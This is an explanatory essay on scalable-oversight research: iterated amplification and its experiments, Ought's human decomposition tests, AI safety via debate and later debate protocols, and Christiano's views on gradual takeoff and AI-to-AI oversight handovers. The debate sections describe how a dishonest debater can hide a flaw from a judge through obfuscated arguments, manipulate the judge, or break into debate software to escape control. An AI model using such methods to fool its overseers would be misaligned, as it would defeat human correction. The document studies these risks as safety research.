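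Some of the divisions let X improve by checking its own guesses against alternatives, without receiving a smaller version of the question. To find the first step on the shortest path, for example, H asks X for its current best guess and compares this with a second candidate, which may be a random neighbour. H keeps whichever one X estimates is closer to the destination.

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question because H′ and X first had to produce the answers that X would learn from. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, H, which is hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers used in ordinary supervised learning.

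The loop settled on the right answers even though it had no outside score and its target kept moving, which resolves the worry about stability, at least for problems of this kind. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the result doesn't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. Their H never made a mistake and always received correct answers to simple factual questions, such as what a locker contains. The questions X trained on also covered all the sub-questions H would ask, and in a realistic case designers would have to ensure this themselves. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI called the idea very preliminary and said it hadn't yet used an actual human but planned to.

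The argument for realistic tasks relies on an analogy with organisations. Teams of people often outperform individuals, and copies of X have no office politics. The division of work doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to learn from.

### What keeps the overseer ahead

ALBA used the throttle to keep each agent weaker than its overseer. The 2018 program has no throttle, and it merges ALBA's numbered series of agents into a single agent that is trained continuously. Christiano had worried about this merger in March 2017, noting that it would be hard to keep such an agent's improvement gradual.

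In the experiment, imitation kept X from getting ahead of its overseer. X was trained only to match the answers of the combined system. If X had somehow reached the correct answer to a question that the overseer got wrong, training would have pushed it back towards the wrong one. Whenever X improved, the overseer improved too, because it was consulting X.

A sudden leap in X's learning would therefore do less harm here than in ALBA. If X mastered six-move trails overnight, the overseer could then handle thirteen-move trails, but X could not reliably answer questions about fifty-move trails until the overseer could.

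The problems became larger only when X matched at least 85% of its training answers. Although this rule looks like a throttle on the model's power, it controlled the difficulty of the problems, and ordinary supervised learning needed the same gradual start.

Imitation was also a simplification. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead train X to maximise a reward defined by the combined system. Christiano later called maximising the overseer's approval his preferred form of distillation. Training on ratings brings back the informed oversight problem, and nothing in the loop automatically limits the model to the overseer's level of ability. As in ALBA, amplification must then add more ability than training does, but in a continuous loop the learning algorithm determines the size of the steps.

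So the reward-based version needs smooth training at least as much as ALBA did, while the version in the experiment needs it much less. Neither requires the frontier of AI capability to advance smoothly in the outside world. The paper doesn't mention takeoff or the pace of AI progress. Its stated key assumption is that a person who coordinates several copies of X can outperform a single copy.

### The "Chinese Room Bureaucracy"

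Yudkowsky had attacked that assumption seven months earlier in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by MIRI. Christiano had described to him a huge organisation of people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, and none of whom sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to think the name was funny but not unfair.

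The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky added that the man couldn't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols mean what. In the same way, thousands of kind people could operate the parts of a machine none of them understands, and their kindness would not affect what the machine does.

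Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He picked it because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it. He couldn't see how any number of workers who knew only arithmetic in the morning and could learn algebra by the evening would invent the technique, unless they were mechanically running an AI they didn't understand. The overseer would then be clever, but nobody would have reason to trust it.

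Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever earns approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that didn't optimise in these ways and to combine them without introducing such optimisation. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case "we're back to square one". The two men disagreed about whether hard thinking can be divided without such a search, and Christiano wanted to settle this by experiment.

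Much may depend on how long each worker has. One reader thought that large teams of scientists, each working for a week, could plausibly safely reproduce any human intellectual progress, but that with ten minutes each they would be "human transistors", passing along pieces of a calculation that nobody could check.

Christiano asked which kinds of thinking would be hard to divide among a group of people. A flash of insight might not be, since the group could generate many candidate ideas and test them, although the test would have to reliably reject ideas that only look good. A skill that exists only as trained intuition is harder to divide. The group would have to relearn it from scratch, and Christiano thought the real question was whether people without that training could eventually do so.

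That answer makes the method depend less on any particular expert, but it can make the overseer very slow. The relativity textbook also remains a serious problem, because a group can't make much use of a theory if nobody can hold enough of it in mind to notice a mistake.

In the same discussion, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task such as inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, and he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one to two years. For hard tasks, he expected the demonstrations to be partial, with ordinary people standing in for some branches of the work and filling in the details when challenged.

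Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano said researchers were making reasonable progress, but "much slower than I had hoped". They were working on physics questions, which he considered easier than his original example. He invited the reader to ask again in another year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him.

### Exact and inexact imitation

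Yudkowsky was excited by one part of the scheme, the exact imitation of a trustworthy person, because the imitation would have no qualities that the person lacked. This would avoid a problem that arises when people reward an AI for a result. They can usually check that it did what they asked, but not that it did nothing else. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube perfectly and also use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile-phone signals.

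But Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would probably be smarter than anyone alive.

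Developers would then need a superintelligence to produce the first safe assistant, and by that time other people could have built dangerous AI. A gradual takeoff wouldn't solve this, because the method would still become available only after the danger had arrived.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't depend on it. His imitations could be clumsy and make mistakes "all over the place", as long as they weren't pursuing harmful goals. To ensure this, he wanted a smarter overseer that could see into the model's reasoning, along with methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave badly. He regarded both as hard, unsolved problems. If Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible to solve, Christiano would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed.

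This reply deals with the timing, since weak and clumsy models will exist long before superintelligent ones. But it makes safety depend mostly on the other two methods instead of imitation, and the 2018 experiment tested neither. Each question in the experiment had one right answer, so any difference between X and a perfect imitation appeared as an ordinary error. A human assistant's work has no single right answer to check it against, so a harmful difference might look like good work.

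The two also argued about efficiency. Christiano had once suggested training a million varied models to predict a person's behaviour and removing those whose predictions failed. Yudkowsky estimated that this would need at least 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, and that the AI would take a million times more computing to run than a rival's. By 2018 Christiano had become pessimistic about the idea and agreed that a millionfold slowdown was out of the question. He thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed", consistent with his demand for competitive methods.

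Others doubted that amplification would come anywhere near this limit. Christiano wrote in 2017 that the basic strategy had a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, of eventually training safe agents that matched the best reinforcement learners. One reader of the AlphaGo Zero essay was much less hopeful. Assuming that developers would distil only by supervised learning they could trust to be safe, this reader gave a 30% chance that OpenAI could build human-level AI this way within ten times as long as it would need for an unaligned system.

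Shah summarised the dispute in his newsletter and was most worried about decomposition and imitation. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks are hard to divide, but he expected experiments to settle the question.

### Ought's tests with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran some of those experiments. It studied what it called factored cognition, in which people solve a complex problem together while each sees only a small part of it. Most of its tests used people and no machine learning, so they are evidence only about the amplification step.

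*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes one test from late 2018. Volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Altogether, 103 programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

The longest chain involved 41 people and nearly seven hours of work, and still failed. A mistake in a single line of code was never fixed because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it. One participant recalled spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. The work went best when somebody had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

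Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person working alone. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and practice might have helped. The relay also passed work along a chain, whereas amplification uses a tree in which somebody designs each sub-question for the person who will answer it. But the amplified overseer has to outperform its parts, and dividing the work seems to have made people less effective in this test.

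Other work succeeded more on tasks with exact rules. Ought (2018) reported that a prototype learned to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation. After two small worked examples, it handled every later expression automatically. As in OpenAI's experiment, though, people already knew how to divide the task into simple steps.

Ought then switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's work, as it described in *What we do and why* (2019). Christiano had suggested in 2016 that dividing the evaluation would be easier to study and would still raise most of the same difficulties.

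Ought (2020) published the results of one such test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge then rated one step of the argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

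The test covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument and the most favourable rules for combining ratings, Ought accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. But it chose those rules after seeing the data. Under another reasonable set of rules, accuracy fell to 59%, and four in ten accepted claims were false. Judges also disagreed widely when rating the same step.

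One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", and the judges could not tell that he or she meant immature adults. Evidence of the characters' real age was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could convey it. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's complaint, since the whole review conveyed an understanding that none of its pieces did. Ought hoped that larger arguments, and rebuttals in the critics' own words, would help.

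The arguments in this test had about four steps on average, so the test couldn't show what happens in a tree with thousands. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the work as a way to learn whether amplification and debate were viable. Wei Dai, another participant in alignment discussions, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more. Ought had ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

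### Later versions

Researchers continued to develop the theory. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gave the name "imitative amplification" to the version in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a human who has access to it. Hubinger combined this with a second safeguard, in which the amplified system also inspects the model whenever its training target changes. The 2018 experiment lacked this safeguard and checked only X's answers.

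By 2025, research on models that help to train themselves was also citing the 2018 paper. *RLSR* (2025), on reinforcement learning from a model's own rewards, cites it along with LADDER, Simonds and Yoshiyama's method for self-improvement through "recursive problem decomposition". These citations show a shared interest in dividing problems, but they aren't evidence that anyone used Christiano's full method. In iterated amplification, a human decides how to divide a question and what counts as a good answer. A model that sets its own sub-problems and rewards itself could become more capable in a similar way, but without the human judgement that Christiano wanted the process to preserve.

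## Debate: two models of equal ability before a weaker judge

Iterated amplification relies on a person to think of the right sub-questions. Debate gives that job to a second AI, which looks for the weakest point in the first AI's answer. The two are equally able, so debate doesn't need an earlier model that is almost as strong as the latest one. However, the judge is still a person, whose ability doesn't improve as the models do.

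### The rules and an example

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, perhaps with the instruction to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

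Developers train the debaters by self-play, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. One model plays both sides, and training makes it more likely to produce statements that win. People can't judge every debate, so developers can train a reward model to predict their verdicts. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

The paper's example about counting prime numbers also works on a small scale. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but a debater called Alice says 19. The judge can add and has time to test one number, but not all 64. Alice therefore has to give a count for each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

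| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 49 |

Alice's two counts must always add up to her previous claim, so one of them must include the extra prime. Six challenges narrow the error down to 49, which the judge can see is 7 × 7. A range of about a billion numbers would take only thirty challenges.

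*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave a more practical example. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to how a software library behaves, and then to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

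Irving and colleagues based the method on a central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, the best strategy is to be honest, and they hoped self-play would find it without making the models weaker than ones trained with no safety measures.

Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one model proposes an answer, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check, such as a completed Sudoku. Each extra round of objection and reply lets the judge handle more questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the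 class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to cover that full range.

### The digit experiment

Language models were too weak to hold useful debates in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Both debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. The debaters' extra information stood in for greater intelligence.

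The researchers first trained the judge on six randomly chosen non-black pixels from each picture, and it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing three real pixels each, and the judge decided which digit fitted better. The honest player won 88.9% of the time.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
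|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance, which let the honest player choose pixels that counted against that digit. When the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, debate helped much less. The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the players couldn't reveal black pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a line.

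The experiment did not use self-play training. Instead, the debaters chose each move by searching possible games, with 10,000 simulations per move and full access to the judge. The results show that the honest player usually wins this game when both players are strong, but not that training would produce honest players. The judge was also the same throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens as debaters become more capable.

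### Does debate need gradual progress?

ALBA needed each overseer to be more capable than the agent it trained. In debate, the judge can be much weaker than both debaters, but the debaters have to be "approximately matched in strength", as Irving and colleagues put it, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other couldn't refute. Self-play meets this requirement by using the same model on both sides. If a training run made the model ten times as capable overnight, its opponent would improve just as much, and developers wouldn't need an older model to check it.

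The authors intended debate for systems much stronger than people. They hoped it would produce honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), said the method could keep systems aligned "even if AI grows too strong for direct human supervision". Neither the paper nor the announcement forecasts how quickly AI will reach that point.

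Irving and colleagues wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", and they expected the two methods to have similar abilities in theory. Irving explained one practical difference in the podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (Future of Life Institute, 2019). If people assessing a job application never think to ask whether the applicant's name has biased them, amplification may miss the problem, but in debate the opponent can point it out.

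A strong opponent is of little use if the judge can't follow its objections. Irving said the judge has to follow each step until the debate reaches a fact the judge can check. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) warned that some advanced reasoning may depend on concepts people don't understand and can't put into formal rules. Such concepts may exist whether progress is fast or slow, but if they appeared gradually, researchers would have a better chance to train judges or to notice that the verdicts no longer made sense.

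Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggested that debate may correct the biases of judges above some threshold and worsen the biases of judges below it. This was a guess, and nobody knew which side of the threshold people were on. Later experiments varied the judge. The title of one paper states its result: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Another, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), found that an extra turn for rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge.

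Irving also worried about the model that predicts human verdicts. If it needed human-level ability to judge well, developers would need an aligned human-level model before they could train any debaters. Irving and his coauthors hoped that judging would be much easier than debating.

Debate relies more directly on gradual improvement during training to detect manipulation. A strong debater might learn to win by manipulating the judge with words or by breaking into the software that runs the debate. Irving and colleagues thought that developers might notice the first attempts, for example because whichever side spoke first began to win every time. Developers would get that warning only if the model became somewhat good at manipulation before it became dangerously good. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the warning wouldn't help if the first successful attempt let the model escape human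 control.

They also thought training could be unsafe even if it would eventually produce honest models. Both debaters might become honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose them. One could then start lying again and win. In 2018 they imagined debaters starting from random behaviour and improving together. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) instead proposes starting with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Such a model could be very capable in its first debate, so developers wouldn't see its skills develop from nothing.

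Researchers also need time to find out which debates people can judge. Irving and Askell proposed starting with people in all three roles, without waiting for AI that could debate. OpenAI had already tried this informally with experts in theoretical computer science. In one debate, the non-expert who had been in the room chose the liar because nobody had corrected a misunderstanding about the question. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. Two debates are weak evidence, but they show that the outcome can depend heavily on details of the rules.

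Irving and Askell thought the full project might need tens of thousands of people. They wanted early results partly because finding out that a method fails "gives us more time to switch to others". Their plan benefits from having time to respond, but they tried to gain that time by starting early rather than relying on a forecast that they would have it.

Elsewhere, Irving and colleagues did rely on being able to wait. They thought that if people could trust an AI only when it could explain its answers, people could still get most of the benefits "as long as the delay is acceptable". In the interview, Irving said that debaters should be able to win by admitting that nobody knows the answer yet, which would let people put off the hardest ethical decisions. He thought putting them off was safe, but called this "a very strong assumption about the world". That assumption is less likely to be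 true if a careless rival is a few months behind.

Irving expected harder questions to need longer debates, and eventually a different method. People might use a trusted debating system to help design its replacement. This would bring back some of ALBA's step-by-step approach, since the first system would have to be good enough to help check the second.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. This continued the work they and colleagues had described in *Writeup* on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. Many of the judges they hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they introduced a screening test. They also changed the rules to stop particular tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules would let the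 opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, without access to the later debate.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In either case, the few steps the judge has time to check will probably be correct.

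Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, an enormous number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these reasons is false, but can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. Bob could refute Alice's count of primes up to 64 by finding the half that was wrong, but here Bob may be as capable as Alice and still not know which reason to challenge.

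A judge might learn to distrust this argument because its structure looks odd. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct misleading arguments that looked like honest ones for every question they had been studying. They chose a supporting claim that had about a 50% chance of being true if the answer was wrong, argued that the claim was true and that it implied the answer, and then defended both points the same way. In a formal version, each round doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

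Barnes and Christiano concluded that people might be able to trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw in it if its conclusion were wrong. Such an argument must either be fairly short or contain many mistakes in that case. They had previously hoped debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to search. They thought amplification had the same limitation, since someone could divide a question into parts that the model can't answer.

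Slower progress doesn't solve this problem, which can arise whenever hiding a mistake is easier than finding it, whether the debaters are weak or strong. Small steps likewise didn't help with the one-way functions in Taylor's work on informed oversight.

### Protocols that answer the problem

In the original game, a debater who can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument may lose, or at best draw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the second player's task in their prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to choose a claim whose probability Bob got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's errors.

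Suppose Alice makes five claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that each has an 80% chance of being true but that they can't all be true. Alice's conclusion then fails, and her ignorance counts against her in this game because she can't gain much by disputing the 80% figures without knowing which claim is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. "Comparable" has a technical meaning here, because the computing needed in their proof grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a step, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time. The estimator also has to keep up with the prover, so the protocol still needs well-matched players, though it doesn't need an older model as a checker.

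An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An unstable argument may lose even if it is correct, which the authors accepted as the safer mistake. The first version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the revised paper is dated July 2026.

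In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose one of the smaller claims to dispute.

In their example, a conclusion is true if most of 99 research papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so a claim Bob picks at random has about a 26% chance of being false. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob might have only a 2% chance of picking it at random. He can then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

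Bob needs some luck at every level. If he has a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, then in about one debate in a thousand he reaches a false claim that the judge can check. It would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. That is a lot, but dividing every claim into 99 parts at each of the five levels would produce about 9.5 billion claims to check.

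These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they apply to each question separately and honesty is the best strategy for both players whatever the other does. But they still assume that human judgement is right about the final claim. Random choice also doesn't help when an argument has 99 steps that must all be true, since a single mistake makes the argument fail and Bob has only a 1% chance of finding it. Much legal and engineering reasoning depends on long chains of this kind.

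Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the human judge as a black box, asking for verdicts without using any knowledge of how people reach them. Further improvement requires knowing more about human judgement, which in 2019 Irving and Askell had wanted researchers to start studying.

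## How Christiano connected gradual progress to oversight, 2018–2019

Christiano connected gradual AI progress to oversight in essays, interviews and online discussions from February 2018 onwards, rather than in the papers on amplification and debate, which contain no forecast of how fast AI will improve. His clearest statement of the connection is a short comment about how far an overseer would lag behind the model.

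### An overseer nearly as smart as the model

Christiano made the comment during a discussion of evolution under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in May 2018. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the humans it produced care about food, friendship and art, and rarely about spreading their genes. Yudkowsky took this as a warning that training an AI very hard towards one goal could produce a general intelligence with a different goal.

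Christiano replied that evolution involved no effort to prevent the mismatch, whereas developers could try to prevent it. They could train a model on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. They could also try to work out what the model is thinking and use what they learn to design harder tests.

Christiano said that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, tended to answer this by assuming a huge gap in intelligence between the model and its overseer. He thought developers could always avoid this gap, because before they have an extremely intelligent AI they "have (or could choose to train)" a less intelligent one, and before that a weaker one still. A system nearly as smart as the new model can therefore guide its training.

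Christiano thought this would hold even if amplification failed. Developers could still have an overseer that was only slightly less smart than the model. This is a weaker position than ALBA's, which required the overseer to be smarter than the model, and Christiano didn't say how much safety would be lost. He also said he had found MIRI's counterarguments really unconvincing.

The argument has four premises, and they need different kinds of gradual progress.

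| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Developers can get a model slightly weaker than the one they want | Smooth training, or a smooth frontier if they use somebody else's model |
| The weaker model is trustworthy | Success in the previous round, whatever the pace |
| A slightly weaker overseer still notices what matters | Smooth growth in particular skills, such as hiding and detecting faults |
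| Developers stop to use the weaker model before training a stronger one | Time, and rivals who don't punish the delay |

The words "could choose to train" matter for the first premise because they mean that developers could make their own intermediate systems, regardless of what the outside world sees.

The third premise is the weakest, because a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what the overseer catches. Suppose an accountant knows 1,000 ways to hide a loss and the auditor knows 980 of them. The auditor has a 98% chance of recognising a method the accountant picks at random, but no chance if the accountant deliberately picks one of the other 20. This is the informed oversight problem again, and it can arise without any intention to deceive.

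Amplification was meant to fill this gap by giving the overseer more copies of the model and more time. In 80,000 Hours' 2018 interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano compared the arrangement to 20 people overseeing one slightly smarter person. By "slightly" he meant that the 20 were "one gradient step behind". A gradient step is one of the many small adjustments made to a model's parameters during training, so the overseers are copies of the model from just before its latest adjustment.

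Even abrupt progress is gradual from one training step to the next. If a model doubles in ability within 1,000 steps of a million-step training run, a chart of the whole run will show a sudden jump. But each step improves the model by only about 0.07%, so judges one step behind are almost as capable as the model. If the developers update the judges only every 1,000 steps, the judges will be half as capable as the model by the end of the jump.

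The judges have to rate the model's ordinary actions and also search for situations in which it would behave badly, ideally by inventing tests that it can't distinguish from real life. Christiano said that researchers understood the search less well than the rating.

### Leaving the next AI as well placed as its builders

In an August 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Christiano said that if each AI helps to oversee the next, today's researchers need to get only the next handover right. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people had been in when they built it. MIRI's standard for success, by contrast, was that nobody ever create an unaligned intelligence.

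He explained this by imagining someone who breeds animals to be modestly smarter than humans, docile and friendly. He thought that might well work. As he understood MIRI's objection, no breeder could produce an animal that would stay friendly after radical changes in its intelligence or circumstances. Christiano didn't see why the breeder would have to, since the first animal needed to be only slightly superhuman and could then help breed a slightly smarter friendly one.

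Christiano favored leaving later problems to later systems partly because those systems would be smarter and know more about their own situation, so work done now was less likely to matter. Leaving those problems aside also gave researchers a cleaner problem to solve. An AI might make a mistake while building a nuclear reactor, he said, but some of that risk is a matter for experts on nuclear waste. Future AIs might not need to solve alignment in the same way, since they might agree among themselves not to build anything more dangerous.

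In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said people would at first adjust the training of AI systems themselves. Later the current generation of AI systems would do most of that work, so oversight could speed up along with development. He imagined people giving their last piece of feedback in 2042 because they had an AI they trusted to judge as they would. That AI would never have trained on the events of 2043, so its job would be to help train a successor.

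This plan depends heavily on small steps between AI generations and less on calendar time. Once AI does most of the checking, a year's worth of oversight might fit into a month. Calendar time matters more during the early handovers, because people still do much of the work at human speed.

Christiano and MIRI disagreed about what happens to small faults as each generation of AI hands over to the next. He thought MIRI expected things to go a little further wrong with each generation, while he found it plausible that each generation would be better at preventing this. If every handover multiplies the size of a fault by 0.9, the fault shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 handovers. If the factor is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. Knowing that the steps are small isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, and Christiano said it was "very hard to know".

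He still held this view in 2021, when he told Filan that many future dangers would be problems for a civilisation run largely by AI. If that civilisation changed as much in two years as people had in centuries, and then fought a nuclear war, people might blame the AI they had built. Christiano compared this to blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution. The comparison is reasonable for dividing up research problems, but the war would be just as harmful to the people living through it.

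### Some time to experiment, but only a few years

In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), Christiano also connected slow takeoff to the time available for safety work. If takeoff was slow, people would see well before AI could kill them that it was going to transform the world. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to respond. But this would all happen within a few years, while the world was changing very quickly, and he thought people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

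One reader replied that slow takeoff might be worse, because the first safe AI might have to compete with unsafe AIs already in use. In a fast takeoff, it would face only human opponents and would need just enough power to stop anyone from building an unsafe AI.

Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier. He wrote that some plans would work only if takeoff was slow and others only if it was fast, but he doubted that either kind would do well in the real world, which would be messier than both scenarios. He trusted a plan that worked across several simple scenarios more than a collection of plans that each suited one. He compared relying on such a collection to overfitting, in which a model closely matches its training examples but fails on new ones.

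In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he expanded on this by saying he expected developers to press a new button every day. People who expect a fast takeoff often imagine a single moment when somebody switches on an AI that either destroys the world or doesn't. Christiano thought a mistake would make for a bad day but wouldn't end the world until, say, the 60th button. Before then, people could learn from what went wrong.

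Christiano was not sure enough of slow takeoff to plan for it alone. Asked about the chance that the first developer of powerful AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, he said that others might put it at two thirds and he might put it at a quarter. He thought both sides should choose policies that would work either way. He was most sympathetic to the fast view because AI might simply improve very quickly, without anything else strange happening. If AI improved as much every three months as it would from a doubling in brain size, only a few months might separate barely useful systems from ones that gave their owner a strategic advantage, and a developer could keep them secret for that long.

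Christiano also discussed whether researchers should focus on fast takeoff, since a slow one would give other people time to do the work later. He thought this made present work perhaps twice as valuable if takeoff was fast, or at most slightly more than twice. He expected a slow takeoff to include a year or two in which many people scrambled to fix the problem, and earlier research would make them more effective.

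### The price of safety in a crowded field

The reader's point about competition is a serious objection to treating gradual takeoff as good news for safety, and Christiano accepted much of it. He told 80,000 Hours that if the leading developer has no great advantage, it can't pick a few easy, well-defined tasks for its AI. It needs safe AI for everything people want to use AI for, and that AI has to compete in a world full of other systems. He said competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, but then guessed that about a third of the problem would remain without it, because people also want nicer things sooner.

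In the same interview he suggested that the cost of a given AI capability might halve every six to twelve months. If so, a safety method's added cost can be converted into a delay. A method that multiplies costs by k puts its user log₂ k halving periods behind an equally funded rival.

| Cost of the safe AI compared with the unsafe one | Delay if costs halve every 12 months | Delay if costs halve every 6 months |
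|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 20 months |

Christiano thought that AI might take about two years to go from having a very significant economic effect to doing everything. A tenfold overhead would therefore put a careful developer behind for most or all of the takeoff. A developer with a four-year lead could absorb that overhead and still finish first, but gradual progress makes such leads unlikely. Gradual progress thus helps a developer check each model, but it also makes a slow method of checking a greater competitive disadvantage.

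Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019) gives a partial answer, building on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as that AI can, then by symmetry people should end up with about 99% of the influence. If aligned AI can copy, or "steal", any strategy that works, it doesn't have to defeat unaligned AI outright.

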